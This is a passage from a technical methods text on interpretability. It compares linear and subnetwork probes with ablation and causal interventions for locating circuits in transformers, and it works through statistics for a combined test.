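Many recent studies use a simpler control that doesn't measure memorization. They shuffle the labels among the prompts, retrain the probe and test it on held-out data. No probe can predict labels assigned at random to prompts it has never seen, so even one with a billion weights would score 50%. Gupta and Shenk nevertheless concluded from accuracies between 49.4% and 50.5% that the probe's capacity could not explain any of its accuracy on the real labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across sequences ten times for each of three model seeds, and its control accuracies stayed within about a quarter of a point of the baseline. Hewitt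 and Liang's control does measure memorization, because the same words, with the same random tags, occur in both the training and the test sentences.

Shuffled labels can still reveal other mistakes, such as picking the best of many probes on the test data, which would raise the control accuracy above chance. But if both sets score 50% on shuffled labels, subtracting the control doesn't change the subnetwork probe advantage.

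A control task for IOI in Hewitt and Liang's sense would give each name a fixed random value of 0 or 1 and label each prompt by the value of its repeated name. The test prompts would be new but use the same names. This would measure how easily a probe can look up a name in a head's output. A simpler precaution is to test the real probe on names absent from training, so that memorizing names doesn't help.

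Control tasks penalize some heads in the IOI circuit for performing the function that the circuit's discoverers attribute to them. These heads pass on names, so a probe will easily look up names in their outputs, and they will have high control accuracy and low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that probes a model through a prompt instead of a classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests showed the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe could have learned a random task, because activations cannot encode one.

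*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how the control task is built. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best system for the control task is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a linguistic one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse even if it is accurate, and the method needs less tuning.

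Selectivity is still the usual check. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Mechanistic Validity* treats a selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. That threshold is hard to defend because selectivity depends so much on the control. Hewitt and Liang's ordinary linear probe has 97.2% accuracy but would fail because its selectivity is 0.26. With two balanced labels and a shuffled control, control accuracy is about 50%, so the threshold requires about 80% accuracy. Reporting the real and control accuracies for both the circuit and the complement is more informative than any single threshold.

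### Subnetwork probing and circuit probing

Subnetwork probing has a similar name but is a different method. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced it to test whether the language model BERT already contains what it needs for a linguistic task. An ordinary probe with a hidden layer (an MLP probe) could learn the task itself, so subnetwork probing adds only a simple classifier to the end of the model, then searches for weights to delete so that the remaining network performs the task.

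Each weight, or group of weights, gets a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. A mask that could only be 0 or 1 would have no useful gradient, so during training each mask is a random value whose distribution the method can adjust smoothly, with a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. Gradient descent minimizes

average task loss + λ × expected share of masks that are not zero,

where a larger λ leaves a smaller subnetwork.

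The subnetworks' reported advantage is over the MLP probe, not over the rest of the network. On the full pretrained model, the subnetworks scored 93.4 against the MLP probe's 90.3 for part-of-speech tagging, 86.9 against 76.7 for parsing, and 87.9 against 84.8 for recognizing names of people, places and organizations. The subnetworks also took far less information to specify. They still did well on tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, one on-or-off mask for each large weight matrix, while the MLP probe got much worse at about 20,000 bits.

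A good probe should also do badly on a model with random weights, since such a model has learned nothing. The results on this test are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. With all weights randomized, the subnetworks scored much lower than the MLP probe on names (30.8 against 53.3) and slightly lower on parsing, but slightly higher on part-of-speech tagging.

Later researchers used the mask without the probe. To compare the method with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues trained the mask to match the full model's output instead of a set of labels, and blended in activations from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) stays closer to the original method and uses its sparsity penalty to find a subnetwork for a task.

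*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces circuit probing, which also learns a mask, but for an intermediate variable. The mask is trained to select neurons in one attention or MLP block whose combined output is similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and different for inputs that don't. To check the result, Lepori et al. took one example output for each value, assigned held-out outputs to the nearest example, and counted how often this gave the right value. They then ablated the selected neurons to see whether the model needed them.

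Lepori and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute *a*² + *b* modulo 113, a task that doesn't require *b*². Linear probes still decoded *b*² with 100% accuracy, because the activations reveal which number *b* is and the probe can learn each number's square. Circuit probing reached 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Ablation was less informative here, since removing the supposed circuit for *b*² destroyed the model's performance even though the model didn't compute *b*². Lepori and colleagues rejected that circuit because circuit probing's accuracy was near chance.

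They also ran a comparison that resembles the two-part test, but only for ablation. In GPT-2 small, they found neurons in the attention block of layer 6 that track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Ablating these neurons made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while ablating random sets of the same number of neurons from outside the circuit did no harm. Adding a decoding comparison would not be straightforward, because circuit probing selects neurons for how well their output separates the labels. On the prompts used for the search, this selection would give the circuit an advantage under a probe, just as choosing heads for large effects gives them a high d-prime.

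### The symbolic regression study

Van Breda and Acar made the most direct measurement of a subnetwork probe advantage, using a transformer that writes equations from a set of data points. They found 28 circuits for eight operators, such as addition and sine, by varying the type of patching and the measure of performance. The circuits were large, containing 40% to 78% of the eligible components, and 13 of the 28 passed all of the study's checks.

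Van Breda and Acar drew ten components at random from inside each circuit and ten from outside it. They trained probes on each component to predict whether the equation contained the operator. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, which makes 200 probes per circuit, and averaged the ten accuracies for each component. They split 1,000 examples into 700 for training, 100 for choosing the best version of the probe and 200 for testing. The probes had a hidden layer of ten units, so they were not strictly linear, although van Breda and Acar describe the results in terms of linear decodability.

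| Operator | Circuits | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.208 |
| Cosine | 5 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 | 0.402 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.186 |
| Logarithm | 5 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.015 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.189 |
| Power | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.482 |
| Sine | 5 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.565 |
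| Tangent | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.061 |

Probe accuracy, rounded to two decimal places, was higher inside the circuit in 17 cases, equal in eight and lower in three, with an average advantage of about 0.02. Probes on components outside the circuits still averaged 93% accuracy, probably because information about the operator spreads to parts of the network that don't use it for the task.

Only two of the 28 differences were significant at the 5% level, both for the logarithm (p = 0.015 and 0.029). This is weak evidence, because two or more of 28 independent tests would be significant about 41% of the time even if no circuit had any advantage. Neither result is significant after correcting for 28 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.002. Circuits for the same operator also share most of their components, so the 20 results in the 17 to 3 split are far from independent, and the split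 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Faulty circuits can't explain all of the small differences, because the cosine circuits that passed every check had an advantage of at most 0.01. A ceiling effect is a more likely explanation for these circuits, since accuracy outside them was already 97%.

The study used a paired t-test, which compares each circuit component with a particular partner. Pairing makes sense if the partners share something, such as their layer, but van Breda and Acar drew both groups at random and don't state how they formed the pairs. This seems to have mattered little, since an unpaired test on their published means and standard deviations for the strongest logarithm result gives a p-value of about 0.01, close to their 0.015. The lack of layer matching is a bigger weakness, because a small advantage for the circuit could come from which layers its components are in.

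### Seeds, heads and sample size

An invented example shows how little ten components a side can establish. Suppose that the probes average 0.86 inside a circuit and 0.81 outside, with a standard deviation of 0.06 among the components in each group. The standard error of the difference is

0.06 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.027,

so *t* = 0.05 / 0.027 ≈ 1.9. With 18 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11. An advantage of 0.05 is then compatible with no advantage at all and with one twice as large.

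The test compares components in the circuit with components outside it, so the sample size is ten per group even if each probe is trained with ten seeds. A new seed repeats the training on the same activations from the same component, so the variation between seeds reflects the training procedure and not differences between components. Counting each seed as a separate observation would wrongly give 100 per group, and the same calculation would then produce *t* = 5.9 and a p-value of around one in 50 million.

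If the standard deviation is 0.06 among components and 0.01 among seeds, the variance of a group's average over *n* components and *s* seeds is

0.06² / *n* + 0.01² / (*n* × *s*).

With ten components, going from one seed to ten lowers the standard error only from 0.0192 to 0.0190. Extra seeds should help even less for a linear probe with an L2 penalty, because its training loss has a single minimum and every seed should arrive at nearly the same weights. Retraining on the same data with more seeds also can't reduce the error from the test prompts. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of 1.8 points. van Breda and Acar avoided the mistake by averaging over seeds before the statistical test.

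Testing more components makes a difference easier to detect. With the same means and standard deviation, 26 heads in each group would give *t* = 3.0 and *p* = 0.004. About 24 in each group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the 5% level. Probes for all 144 heads in the model would take minutes to train, so there is no reason to sample only ten heads from the IOI circuit.

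Even separate heads are not fully independent observations, because they read the same residual stream and share test prompts. It is therefore safer to apply the permutation test from the causal half to the difference in average accuracy than to use a t-test. For the joined design, each shuffle requires training new probes, which takes longer but is feasible for a few hundred shuffles.

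## Why linear probes can miss or misplace a circuit

A circuit can pass every causal check and still have almost no subnetwork probe advantage. The cosine circuits that van Breda and Acar found in their equation-writing transformer are an example. More data or better-trained probes would not necessarily help, because a transformer can hold information it doesn't use, and a linear probe may be unable to recover some of what it does use.

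### Information spreads beyond the circuit

Suppose a circuit head computes whether the first or second name in the prompt is repeated, and adds the result to the residual stream as *s* × *v*, where *s* is 1 or −1 and *v* is a fixed vector of 768 numbers. This term stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A later head with attention weight *a* on this position multiplies the stream there by a fixed matrix *W*, so its output contains *a* × *s* × *Wv* among other terms. A probe on that head can recover *s* unless *Wv* is close to zero or the other terms obscure it.

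If enough heads in the complement hold copies of *s*, probes on both sets score close to 100% and the advantage disappears. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of this saturation, although in layers instead of heads. The study tested Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, on text alone. The tasks were to decide whether a list of movements leads back to the start and to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "True and False".

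Researchers computed the direction that separates the model's average text token from its average image token, then removed it from the residual stream at one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 cut accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or 7 cut navigation accuracy by about 21 points, and removing it at any layer from 0 to 4 cut it by at most 6. In a separate run, removing the direction at layer 20 had no detectable effect.

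A linear probe on the full residual stream showed none of this. It had to tell navigation prompts from Boolean ones, and it scored 100% at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the label was very easy because one task uses words like "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "or". The probe's perfect score is therefore not evidence that spatial information is present at every layer, though the experiment does show that a saturated probe can't locate a mechanism.

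To remove the confound, they trained probes only on navigation prompts, to predict whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The best accuracies were similar in nine other versions and models. In eight of the ten, the probe was most accurate at the first layer, but interventions had their largest effect at a later layer in all of them. The first layer has hardly begun to combine the instructions, so these probes may have relied mostly on which words the prompt contained.

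### Readable information can go unused

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A separate CLS (classification) token collects information from the patches and provides the final answer. The images contained one to ten black shapes, and the model counted them perfectly.

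Huang and Chang ran a model on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. They then copied the remaining object's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the object's patch looks the same in both images, so the activation must have carried information about the total. In the final layers, the same operation had no effect, although linear probes could by then read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

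Both gaps make sense given how the model works. The answer comes from the CLS token, so information in an object token has no effect once attention stops moving it to the CLS token. Copying the CLS token too early has little effect because later layers keep adding to it.

The experiment is less convincing about the reverse case, in which middle-layer object tokens affected the answer but probes read the count from them poorly. In images with three or four objects, copying one object's activation often moved the answer only part of the way, for instance from 1 to 2 when the other image contained three. These tokens seem to hold a rough count, and a probe that has to choose the exact number out of ten will score badly on that. The probes may also have overfitted, because each activation has 768 numbers and the dataset had only 750 training images.

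Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because a formula specifies which intermediate results to look for. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digit's position *D* counts from zero on the right, and the answer is

⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for both *D* = 0 and *D* = 1. Three models averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

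The formula suggests that a model would compute *B*ᴰ, divide *N* by it, round down, and take the remainder. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token for *D*, they predicted *B*ᴰ almost perfectly (*R*² = 1.00, where 1 is perfect) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96). They predicted the final answer best at the output positions in the last layer (0.94).

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for *D*. While the model processed one problem, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from that token with those from a second problem. The quotient depends on *N*, so if the outputs were using the quotient from this token, swapping in a problem with a different *N* should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did a different *B*. When only *D* differed, the model gave the second problem's answer 99.84% of the time.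 The outputs were using the digit position from this token and not the quotient, even though a probe could decode both.

A search for a sparse circuit supported this. A circuit with about a fifth of the attention connections kept 93.4% accuracy, and *N*, *B* and *D* traveled along mostly separate routes that met only at the output positions. Darade and Thorat have evidence against the route the probes suggested, but they don't rule out that the model computes the quotient at the output positions.

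Some of the decodability did not come from learning the task. Probes could also read the intermediate results from untrained networks with random weights, sometimes almost as well as from the trained ones. A regression directly on *N*, *B* and *D* did much worse, with an *R*² of 0.25 for *B*ᴰ and 0.50 for the quotient. Probes probably work on untrained networks because even a random network turns its inputs into hundreds of nonlinear combinations, and a probe can often assemble the target from these. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful extra baseline for the subnetwork probe advantage. If the circuit's heads have the same advantage in the untrained copy, it can't come from anything the model learned.

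### Used information may not be linearly readable

The standard example of information that a linear probe can't read is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. IOI has this structure. In prompts that use only the names Mary and John, the correct answer is Mary when exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1, where *x*₁ is 1 if Mary comes first in the opening clause and *x*₂ is 1 if the first name is the repeated one.

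| Prompt | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John first, Mary repeated | 0 | 0 | John |
| John first, John repeated | 0 | 1 | Mary |
| Mary first, John repeated | 1 | 0 | Mary |
| Mary first, Mary repeated | 1 | 1 | John |

A linear probe predicts "Mary" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive. To get all four rows right, it would need

*b* < 0, *w*₂ + *b* > 0, *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

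Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, but adding the first and last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. A linear rule can get three rows right. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5 fails only on the last row. A trained probe may be less accurate than this. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression minimizes its loss by setting both weights to zero, and then gives "Mary" a probability of 50% on every prompt.

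A head that outputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ as two separate numbers therefore supplies all the information needed to compute the answer, but a linear probe can't decode the answer from its output. If one head outputs *x*₁ and another outputs *x*₂, a linear probe on their joined outputs also fails, because it still computes only a weighted sum.

A linear probe can decode the answer as soon as some component computes the product *x*₁*x*₂, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when the answer is Mary and 0 when it is John. The probe then identifies only the component that computed the product, or a later one that holds a copy of it, and misses the heads that supplied the inputs, even when every part of the circuit is essential.

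Attention combines signals in a similar way, because the score that decides where a head attends is itself a product. Leaving out normalization and a constant scale factor, the score that a head at the end of the prompt gives to an earlier token *j* is

(*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*ⱼ),

where *x* is the residual stream at the end of the prompt, *y*ⱼ is the stream at token *j*, and *W*_Q and *W*_K are the head's query and key matrices. If an earlier head adds *s* to *x*, the score changes by (*W*_Q *s*) · (*W*_K *y*ⱼ). This is how the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The S-Inhibition Heads never need to output "Mary", so a probe for the right name could score at chance on them even though the Name Movers depend on them.

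Wang and colleagues found the S-Inhibition Heads with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. They replaced each head's contribution to the Name Movers' queries and left its other effects alone. Replacing the contributions of four heads lowered the logit difference, and they named these four the S-Inhibition Heads. A linear probe can't do the same test, because it measures what can be decoded from a head's output and not how other heads use that output.

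Other linear methods have the same limitation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores heads by how much they add directly to the output token's logit. It acknowledges that such a linear readout can't detect a head whose contribution appears only after an MLP layer has transformed it.

### The components behind a probe's direction

The part of a network that produces the signal a successful probe reads can differ from the part that produces the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces both in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. In one example, a report quotes a toxic message and describes what the platform did with it. The model may represent the quotation as toxic and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

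They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness, and whether a question needs several steps of reasoning. They then replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder, a substitute network that approximates the MLP outputs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them trace which features contributed most to the probe's score and which contributed most to the logit of the next token, and so sort the features into probe-only, output-only and shared groups.

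They ablated each group in turn. The table gives the probe's average score, then the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only removed | Output-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
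| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the probe's score by 60% and changed no next tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every next token and left the score almost the same. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where the shared features matter most to the probe and removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the next tokens. The reasoning scores start below zero, so a move toward zero also weakens them.

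The way Palit and colleagues formed the groups accounts for some of this. A feature counts as probe-only if it was important enough for the probe's graph but not for the output's, so removing it should mainly affect the probe. The output-only groups were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only ones, which may help explain why removing them changed nearly every token. Removing random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the effect comes from size. Even when the next token doesn't change, the concept may still influence what the model writes later.

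Still, the result suggests a possible problem with the two-part test. If the components that make a label readable are mostly outside the circuit that produces the answer, the control set may contain some of them, and the subnetwork probe advantage could be negative even for an entirely correct circuit.

### When a probe's direction is causal

Probes do sometimes find directions that the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it respond "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing that direction from the residual stream at layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

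To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation *h* as a sum of feature directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by how active the feature is, *f*ᵢ. The probe's score is then approximately

*w* · *h* ≈ sum of *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ).

They ranked all 16,384 features by how closely each aligns with the probe (the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ), and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.1% of answers, two thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed only 6.8%, and removing 16 random features changed 0.7%.

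Choosing features by alignment alone works badly because it ignores their activity, *f*ᵢ. A feature that points almost exactly along the probe's direction but is rarely active adds very little to the score. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by alignment and activity together, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, about as many as removing the whole direction. Only three of those features were among the 16 most aligned. The probe had therefore found a useful direction, but alignment with it was a poor guide to which features mattered.

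The model gave the same answer on more than four fifths of the statements even after losing the whole direction, so it must have other ways of deciding. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal therefore biased the model toward "False" and did not make it more honest. The shared features' lead over features important only to the probe was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. These results all come from one layer of one model.

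### Nonlinear probes

A probe with a hidden layer can solve XOR, because one hidden unit can respond only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. But it can do this on any component that holds both inputs, including a head outside the circuit whose copies no other component uses. Nonlinear probes are therefore likely to raise accuracy outside the circuit as well as inside it. They also carry the risk of memorization that Hewitt and Liang measured.

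Multi-layer probes don't solve the problem of information being spread across many components either. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a four-layer probe on each of a model's 960 attention heads to predict the gap between whether the model's answer was right and how confident it was. The best 526 heads (55%) accounted for 80% of the total predictive signal. If all heads had been equally informative, it would have taken 768, so the signal was somewhat concentrated, but far too spread out to pick out a small circuit. The total also counts the same information more than once when several heads hold copies of it.

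Linear probes for the circuit's intermediate variables are a better option than a probe for the answer, because they can reveal inputs that the answer probe misses. In the IOI example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both linearly readable even though the answer is not. These probes don't help when the rest of the network holds copies of the same variables.

### One-dimensional probes

A probe on a single direction *v* uses only the number *v* · *h*, so it is far less able to exploit irrelevant differences between prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested such a probe on Chameleon-7B, using the direction they had removed in their interventions. It told the two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at layer 5, where the intervention had its largest effect, but its accuracy averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6, 98% over layers 7 to 15, and 68% after that. The one-dimensional probe's accuracy therefore distinguishes the first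 half of the network from the second, which the full probe's did not, but it doesn't single out layer 5.

Random directions also do well at this, which weakens the result further. In the first half of the network, the chosen direction was never more than about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average of 22 random ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, another model that handles images and text, random directions averaged 82.5% at distinguishing navigation from Boolean prompts at the layer with the largest intervention effect, while the direction that mattered most under intervention scored 54%. This gap is not clear evidence of a dissociation between causal effect and decodability, because the two were measured on different tasks. The intervention hardly affected navigation in this model, and its large effect was on questions about colored objects.

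The opposite mismatch occurred in BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A one-dimensional probe on the understanding pathway's direction reached 73%, clearly better than random directions, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. One-dimensional probes are a reasonable way to reduce saturation if the researcher also reports how random directions perform on the same label.

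### Intervening along the probe's direction

The most useful remedy is to remove what the probe reads and see whether the model gets worse at the task. For a direction *v* of length 1, the new activation is

*h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*.

If the task score falls more than it does for random directions, the model was using something along *v*. If it doesn't fall, the information may be unused, but there are several other possible reasons.

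One reason a linear probe can miss or misplace a circuit is that it weights signals by how reliable they are, not by how much the network depends on them. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, *p* and *q*. Both equal the label (1 or −1) plus independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, and later layers use only *p*. The best linear probe weights each number by one over its noise variance, so it gives *q* four times the weight of *p*. Removing the probe's direction turns *p* into (16*p* − 4*q*)/17, which on average still carries 12/17, or 71%, of the original signal. Removing the best direction for reading a label can therefore leave most of the signal that the network uses.

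A probe's direction may also be partly arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth with different amounts of regularization. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or above, but the 30 features with the most weight changed almost completely. Between no regularization and the strongest setting, the overlap was 0.07 (shared features divided by all features on either list). Removing one probe's direction tests only that probe, so the experiment is worth repeating with several regularization settings.

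Where one intervenes also matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The second layer put about 98% of its attention on the bracket to be matched. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

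A linear probe on the residual stream was also 100% accurate at identifying the bracket to match, but removing its direction did far less damage than blocking the connection. Removing the directions for nesting depth and for the distance between brackets had almost no effect. These probes and removals seem to have used the output of the last layer, where attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing the information there would be too late to affect the search.

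When the researchers instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, which suggests that the model uses some of this information for routing. They don't report the same experiment with random directions, a comparison that matters because removing random directions can also do a lot of damage. Removing eight random dimensions from the 64-dimensional residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.485, compared with 0.015 for eight dimensions from the distance probe. The distance probe was also weak, with a correlation of only 0.35 between predicted and true distances, so the small effect of removing its directions is poor evidence that the model ignores distance.

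Random directions should also remove a similar amount of the activation, since a larger change usually does more harm. Zhang and colleagues matched this amount for each token when they removed their direction from layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B. Removing their direction lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on navigation than on Boolean expressions. For 20 matched random directions, this difference averaged −1.9 points, and none came close to 15.2. The effect therefore came from the particular direction, not the size of the change.

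In the two-part test, a researcher can train a probe on each circuit head and each matched control head, then remove the probe's direction from that head's output before it enters the residual stream. Every later component then receives the changed output, which avoids Sharma and colleagues' problem of intervening too late. As in mean ablation, replacing *v* · *h* with its average over prompts is better than replacing it with zero. The drop in logit difference on held-out prompts, minus the average drop for matched random directions, estimates how much the task depends on the information the probe decodes from each head. The researcher should also train a new probe on the changed outputs. If the new probe can still decode the label, the removal was incomplete, and a small drop is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

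## Reading the two results together

Each half of the test either finds a difference between the circuit and the rest of the network or fails to find one, so there are four possible outcomes. In the table, a difference means the circuit's heads score higher than matched controls on held-out prompts.

| Difference found in | Explanations still open | Next experiment | Wording the evidence supports |
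|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The model uses the decoded information, or the heads hold it but matter for another reason | Remove the probe's direction from the heads' outputs; copy the outputs into other prompts | "Ablating these heads harms the task more than ablating others, and the label is easier to decode from them." |
| Causal effect only | Other heads hold copies of the information; the heads carry a different variable or a nonlinear code; they supply a constant signal that the task needs | Compare zero ablation with resample ablation; probe for intermediate variables | "Ablating these heads harms the task more. The probes detected no difference in decodability for this label." |
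| Decodability only | The model doesn't use the information, or other heads compensate when one is missing | Ablate heads in groups; remove the probe's direction from all of them at once | "The label is easier to decode from these heads. The ablations detected no greater effect on the task." |
| Neither | The circuit is wrong, the test is too weak, or several heads do the same job | Ablate the whole circuit; run the same code on a network whose circuit is known | "The test detected no difference on either measure," with both confidence intervals |

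Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice, sometimes in one model, as in the object-counting transformer that Huang and Chang studied.

When only the causal effect differs, comparing zero ablation with resample ablation can show whether the heads supply a constant signal, as it did for Yavuz's questions about capital cities. For two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, however, zeroing 12 selected neurons typically lowered the logit difference by 1.31 times its original size, and inserting their values from another question lowered it by 1.37 times, so the neurons' contribution did depend on the question.

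If the ablations show no effect, redundancy may be the reason. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions systematically miss overdetermined causes, where several are present at once and each is enough to produce the effect.

### Wording the result

The causal and decodability results are better reported separately than combined into one score. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects summary scores for circuits because very different evidence can produce the same total, and it treats disagreement between methods as a finding in itself. For example, a circuit with a large causal difference and no probe advantage could get the same average as one with moderate differences on both, even though the next experiment would be different in each case.

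The framework uses graded verdicts instead. In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing, a claim that rests on linear probes alone is only "Proposed". Intervening along the probe's direction can raise it to "Causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can raise it to "Mechanistically supported". *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses a similar scale with five levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. It places its own five copying heads at the third level, intervention effect.

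A single ladder doesn't suit the two-part test very well, because a circuit can have a large intervention effect without any advantage in decodability, and so qualify for the third rung without qualifying for the second. Plain sentences like those in the table are longer than a label, but they show which part of the test the circuit passed.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical cases were probing results described with verbs that imply the model uses the information, and patching results that referred to "the" circuit when the experiment had found only one of possibly several. The count depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers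 use without meaning anything causal.

### Testing the joint claim

A researcher can claim that the circuit differs on both measures if each test passes at the chosen significance level, usually 5%, with no correction for running two tests. If the joint claim is false, at least one of the differences doesn't exist. The test for that difference passes by chance at most 5% of the time, so both tests pass together at most 5% of the time. The p-value for the joint claim is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

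Requiring both tests to detect a difference lowers power. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the two are independent, the chance that both do is only 64%.

The claim that the circuit differs on at least one measure needs a correction because either test could give a false positive. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The Bonferroni correction tests each measure at 2.5%, which keeps this probability at or below 5% even if the tests are correlated.

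*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) makes the same distinction in general terms, and adds that researchers who draw a separate conclusion from each test need no correction, however many they run. Researchers running clinical trials with two endpoints face the same choice. *A comparison of methods for designing hybrid type 2 cluster-randomized trials* (2025) found that requiring a significant result on both endpoints usually gave more power than adjusting the p-values with Bonferroni.

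Each half of the test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher picks the best of several results within it. If a researcher tries ten independent probe labels and the circuit has no real advantage on any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. Requiring the causal half to pass too doesn't fix this, because if the causal difference is real, a false positive from the probes is enough for the combined test to pass.

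### The invented circuit

The invented circuit from earlier sections has a causal d-prime of 1.7. We assume that this figure comes from held-out prompts and that the permutation test gives p = 0.001. The subnetwork probe advantage, based on ten heads in each group, is 0.05, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.00 to 0.10 and a two-sided p-value of 0.08.

The p-value for a difference on both measures is therefore 0.08, which is not significant at the 5% level. A difference on at least one measure is significant, because 0.001 is below 0.025. But the difference in causal effect is significant by itself, so there is no reason to report this vaguer claim.

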